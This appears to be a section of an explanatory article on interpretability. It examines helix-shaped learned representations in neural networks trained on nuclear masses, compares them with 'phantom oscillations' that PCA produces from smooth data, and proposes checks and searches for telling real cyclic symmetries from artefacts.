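To see what the helix does, Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to the vectors, changed its shape and ran the rest of the network on the result. Stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predictions much as a larger volume term would. For a given Z, the predicted energy per particle forms an arch as N varies, and widening the helix made this arch sharper, much as a larger asymmetry term would. Doubling the number of turns produced repeated arches. These effects were easiest to see in a network trained on the liquid-drop formula, whose helix was cleaner than that of the network trained on real data.

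They also compared the network's last hidden layer with known physics, using cosine similarity to match its principal components to physical terms. One component resembled the volume term and another the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern like the correction for "magic numbers" such as 50 and 82, at which protons or neutrons fill a shell and the nucleus is unusually stable. With many components and terms, some good matches could arise by chance, but a staircase with steps at the magic numbers is less likely to.

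### A double helix

In *The DNA of nuclear models*, Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2025) trained a simpler network on binding energy alone. Its vectors for protons and neutrons formed a double helix, and they used symmetry to explain the helix.

Their explanation starts from the two largest terms. The volume term depends on A, which the network can compute by adding a coordinate proportional to Z to one proportional to N. This sum gives the axis of the helix. The asymmetry term contains (N − Z)², which stays the same if Z and N both increase by one. The network can therefore reuse the same arrangement along the axis, and a helix is a compact way to do so.

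Suppose the vector for Z has angle ωZ around the axis and the vector for N has angle −ωN. Multiplying their coordinates as in clock addition gives the cosine and sine of ω(Z − N), and hence Z − N. Richardson and colleagues found that one turn covers about as many steps as an element has isotopes (versions with different numbers of neutrons). With 30 isotopes, each extra proton adds 12 degrees to the angle. Differences of 0 and 30 would then give the same cosine and sine, but the network rarely has to tell them apart.

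When the researchers changed the radius of the helix in a trained network, the asymmetry term grew or shrank as expected. They also trained a network on artificial data containing only the volume and asymmetry terms, and it formed a nearly symmetrical double helix. These results are good evidence that the radius matters for the asymmetry term and that the two terms are enough to produce a helix, but they don't establish how the network extracts Z − N. Richardson and colleagues showed that the products recover this difference from the vectors, and that a network could build the products from sums and simple nonlinear functions, but they didn't trace this step through the neurons.

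The symmetry does not require a helix either. Each step along a helix includes the same turn, but the symmetry allows that turn to be any angle, including zero, which gives a straight line. Kitouni and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, still arranged the neutron numbers along a continuous curve, but not a helix. Their accuracy on unseen nuclei was fairly similar to that of networks trained with the penalty. The penalty therefore helps determine the shape, so one could not have predicted the shape from the symmetry alone.

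### Other work on nuclei

Richardson and colleagues found that the network's smaller corrections to the energy were approximately a function of Z plus a function of N. This was their most useful result for physics, and it didn't come from a symmetry. Physicists had described the pattern in 1969 but had largely stopped using it.

If the pattern is right, a nucleus's most informative neighbours should be those with the same Z or the same N. The researchers tested this by correcting WS4, a leading physics model, with its errors on neighbouring nuclei. WS4's typical error is 279 keV (thousand electronvolts). Using the four nearest neighbours that share Z or N reduced it to 175 keV, while using the four diagonal neighbours reduced it only to 277 keV. A more careful version of the correction reached 115 keV. The correction for each nucleus didn't use that nucleus's own measurement, so this is a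 proper test. It also doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the network.

*Physics-structured cooperative neural network for baseline-free nuclear mass modeling* (2026) also found an even–odd pattern in learned values for neutron numbers. To look for kinks at the magic numbers, it compared values two steps apart, which largely cancels that pattern.

Other physicists build a symmetry into the network. *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (Dang, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses two approximate symmetries, SU(3) and SU(4). SU(3) relates the ways particles can move within a shell, and SU(4) treats protons and neutrons of either spin as four states of one particle. The researchers calculated five quantities for each nucleus from these symmetries.

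Their best network computes its correction to the liquid-drop formula as a weighted sum of the five quantities, with weights that depend on Z and N. On 71 newly measured nuclei its error was 0.41 MeV (million electronvolts), against 0.83 and 0.86 for two networks that took the quantities as ordinary inputs. All three networks used the same quantities, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the weighted sum helps than that the symmetries do. The most important SU(4) quantity is almost exactly a quadratic function of |N − Z|, which a researcher could have included without knowing about SU(4).

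### Waves from a moving lamp

A helix in the principal components may have a simpler explanation. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA tends to turn smooth data into waves even if nothing in the data oscillates. They were commenting on work by the neuroscientist Shinn, who called these waves "phantom oscillations".

For example, suppose someone carries a lamp once down a straight corridor past six light sensors. The nearest sensor reads 2 and its neighbours read 1. At either end, the wall reflects some light back, so the last sensor reads 3. This gives six snapshots, one for each position of the lamp. After subtracting the average snapshot, the first three principal components are:

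| | Sensor 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.71 | −0.97 | 50% |
| Second | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 32% |
| Third | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 14% |

These are cosine waves with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cycles, though the lamp moves in only one direction. The first component separates the two ends of the corridor, which is the largest difference between snapshots. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, but neighbouring sensors still tend to rise and fall together, so it separates the middle from the ends. Each later component must change sign one more time than the one before to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

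Plotting the first two components gives an arch. In three dimensions, the snapshots wind slightly more than once around the first axis while moving steadily along it. A smooth open sequence can therefore look like a short helix.

Small differences in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers brain cells that all respond with the same bell-shaped pulse, but at slightly different times. If a pulse z(t) comes early by a small time τ, it becomes approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the pulse's slope. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. PCA finds the slope as a separate component, although there is only one kind of pulse.

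Researchers have found these patterns in several fields. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes periodic patterns in genetic maps and in the paths that networks' weights follow during training, citing *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) for the genetic case. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found turning points in such plots of training, but treated them as meaningful only because a separate measure of the networks' errors showed the same trend.

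Waves can also come from a true symmetry. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates principal components to Fourier modes in physical systems that look the same after a shift. In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of a random list of numbers and shifted each one by a random amount. The principal components of the copies are sine and cosine waves, as the shift argument predicts, even though the original list contains no wave.

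### The reply from nuclear physics

Kitouni and colleagues knew about phantom oscillations and gave two reasons for thinking their components were meaningful. The first was that a network using only a few principal components kept most of its accuracy. This shows that the components carry information the network needs, but phantom waves can carry such information too. In the corridor, the first three components account for 96% of the variance and are enough to locate the lamp.

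Their second reason, that the components had richer structure than phantom waves would, is convincing for the even–odd split. Smoothness makes neighbours similar, but the split puts 50 closer to 52 than to 51 along one component. In the corridor, the component that alternates from sensor to sensor holds only 0.3% of the variance. The pairing term also gives a reason to expect the split, because its factor δ is half of (−1)^Z + (−1)^N, the sum of a wave of period 2 in the number of protons and another in the number of neutrons.

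The even–odd split doesn't settle where the helix comes from. Comparing networks trained on different properties gives better evidence. Some order appeared for many of the properties, but the helix appeared only for binding energy. If smooth order were enough to produce a helix, the other networks should have had helices too. The artificial data are less helpful, because the volume and asymmetry terms are both smooth.

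In a true helix, the two components that go around the axis have the same frequency and similar variance. In the corridor, they have different frequencies and account for 32% and 14% of the variance. A long helix with several regular turns would therefore be hard to explain by smoothness alone. Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the stretch that looked most like a helix, which makes it harder to judge how regular the whole curve is.

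Another nuclear model shows how easy it is to meet the conditions for phantom waves. *Optimizing artificial neural networks for dipole strength predictions in light nuclei* (2026) gave each proton number a learned three-dimensional vector. Neighbouring proton numbers had similar vectors, and the distance between vectors generally increased with the difference in proton number. Principal components of such vectors would probably look like waves, but those waves would not be evidence of cycles in nuclear physics.

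### Telling a cycle from a line

Sine-shaped components therefore aren't enough to identify a cyclic symmetry. Historical years, for example, have them even though they don't form a cycle. Six checks help to tell the possible explanations apart.

| Check | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the ends join | An open line | A loop with no regular spacing |
| Paired eigenvalues | An open line with a separate eigenvalue for each wave | Eigenvalues that are close by coincidence |
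| Shuffled labels | A method that finds the pattern in any order | A smooth open line |
| Held-out data | A pattern fitted to noise | A smooth open line |
| Predicted amplitudes | Shapes made of the same waves in other proportions | Any cause that gives the same similarities |
| Causal intervention | A pattern the network ignores | A useful curve with no symmetry |

The first check needs the full set of activations, not just a plot. In the corridor, the snapshots from the two ends are further apart than any other pair, but they are at the same point in a plot of the second and fourth components.

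The second check is the most specific to cycles. If the corridor were circular, with no end walls, the first four components would account for 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% of the variance. In the straight corridor, they account for 50%, 32%, 14% and 4%. Real cycles are only approximately symmetric, so the two values in each pair won't match exactly, and a researcher should decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

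Shuffling labels is the most common control in this area, but it can't distinguish a cycle from a line because it destroys the order of both. To separate them, a researcher has to fit both a closed curve and an open one. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar for GPT-J when they compared their helix with a polynomial, and the comparison of different symmetries for Bach's chords uses the same principle.

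A prediction of amplitudes is stronger if the similarities and activations come from different sources. An intervention tests whether a model uses a curve, which doesn't show that the curve has a symmetry. A model can use curves that have none, such as those for letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. For periodic signals, a researcher also has to check that a probe can read the remainders.

### Searching for a symmetry nobody suspects

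These checks all start with a proposed symmetry. A researcher who has none in mind can instead search for a transformation that leaves a network's output nearly unchanged. This reverses the Lie-derivative method, in which the researcher chooses the transformation. For a network f that predicts a number from Z and N, the search could work as follows:

1. Choose a family of candidate transformations, such as all small shifts that change Z by an amount proportional to a and N by an amount proportional to b, with a² + b² = 1.
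2. For each nucleus, calculate how fast the output changes as Z increases and as N increases. Call these rates p and q.
3. The output changes at the rate ap + bq under the shift. Average the square of this rate over all the nuclei.
4. Find the a and b that make the average smallest. They form the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of a 2×2 matrix, which has the averages of p² and q² on the diagonal and the average of pq in the other two places.
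5. Apply larger shifts to new nuclei and check that the output still barely changes.

If f is (N − Z)², then p = −2(N − Z) and q = 2(N − Z), so the rates always cancel when a = b. The smallest eigenvalue is zero, and the search finds the symmetry behind the double helix, in which Z and N increase together.

The search would probably miss that symmetry in the binding energy as a whole. Using only the volume and asymmetry terms, with the coefficients that Dang and colleagues fitted, adding one proton and one neutron to a nucleus with 44 protons and 56 neutrons raises the energy by about 32 MeV, mostly through the volume term. Turning a neutron into a proton raises it by only about 10 MeV. The search would therefore favour a trade between protons and neutrons. To find the other symmetry, it would have to examine the right part of the network's computation, and choosing that part already requires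 some understanding of the network.

The same calculation works for rotations and other linear transformations, with an unknown matrix in place of a and b. But the matrix grows quickly with the size of the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a general matrix acting on it has about 23 billion entries. In practice, the researcher has to restrict the candidate matrices, which brings back some of the guesswork.

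For words, one could search for reorderings that leave the co-occurrence matrix nearly unchanged. Twelve months have 479 million possible orderings, and larger families of words have far too many to try. Allowing any matrix as the transformation, instead of only reorderings, makes the search easier but meaningless. Flipping the sign of one eigenvector leaves any symmetric matrix unchanged, so the search would find a symmetry in every co-occurrence matrix.

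One could also search the data for symmetries without a trained network. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* uses a classifier to test whether transformed examples can be told apart from the originals. A second network could learn a transformation that reduces the classifier to guessing. It would need a penalty for changing the examples too little, because the classifier can't tell unchanged examples from the originals. Even if the search found a symmetry in the data, a network trained on that data might not have learned it.

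None of the mechanisms described so far in language and vision models came from an automatic search of this kind. The tools of Fel and colleagues and of Bhalla and colleagues come closest, but they only gather related features and don't identify a symmetry group or show how the network computes with it. In the nuclear network, too, people saw the helix first and worked out the symmetry afterwards.
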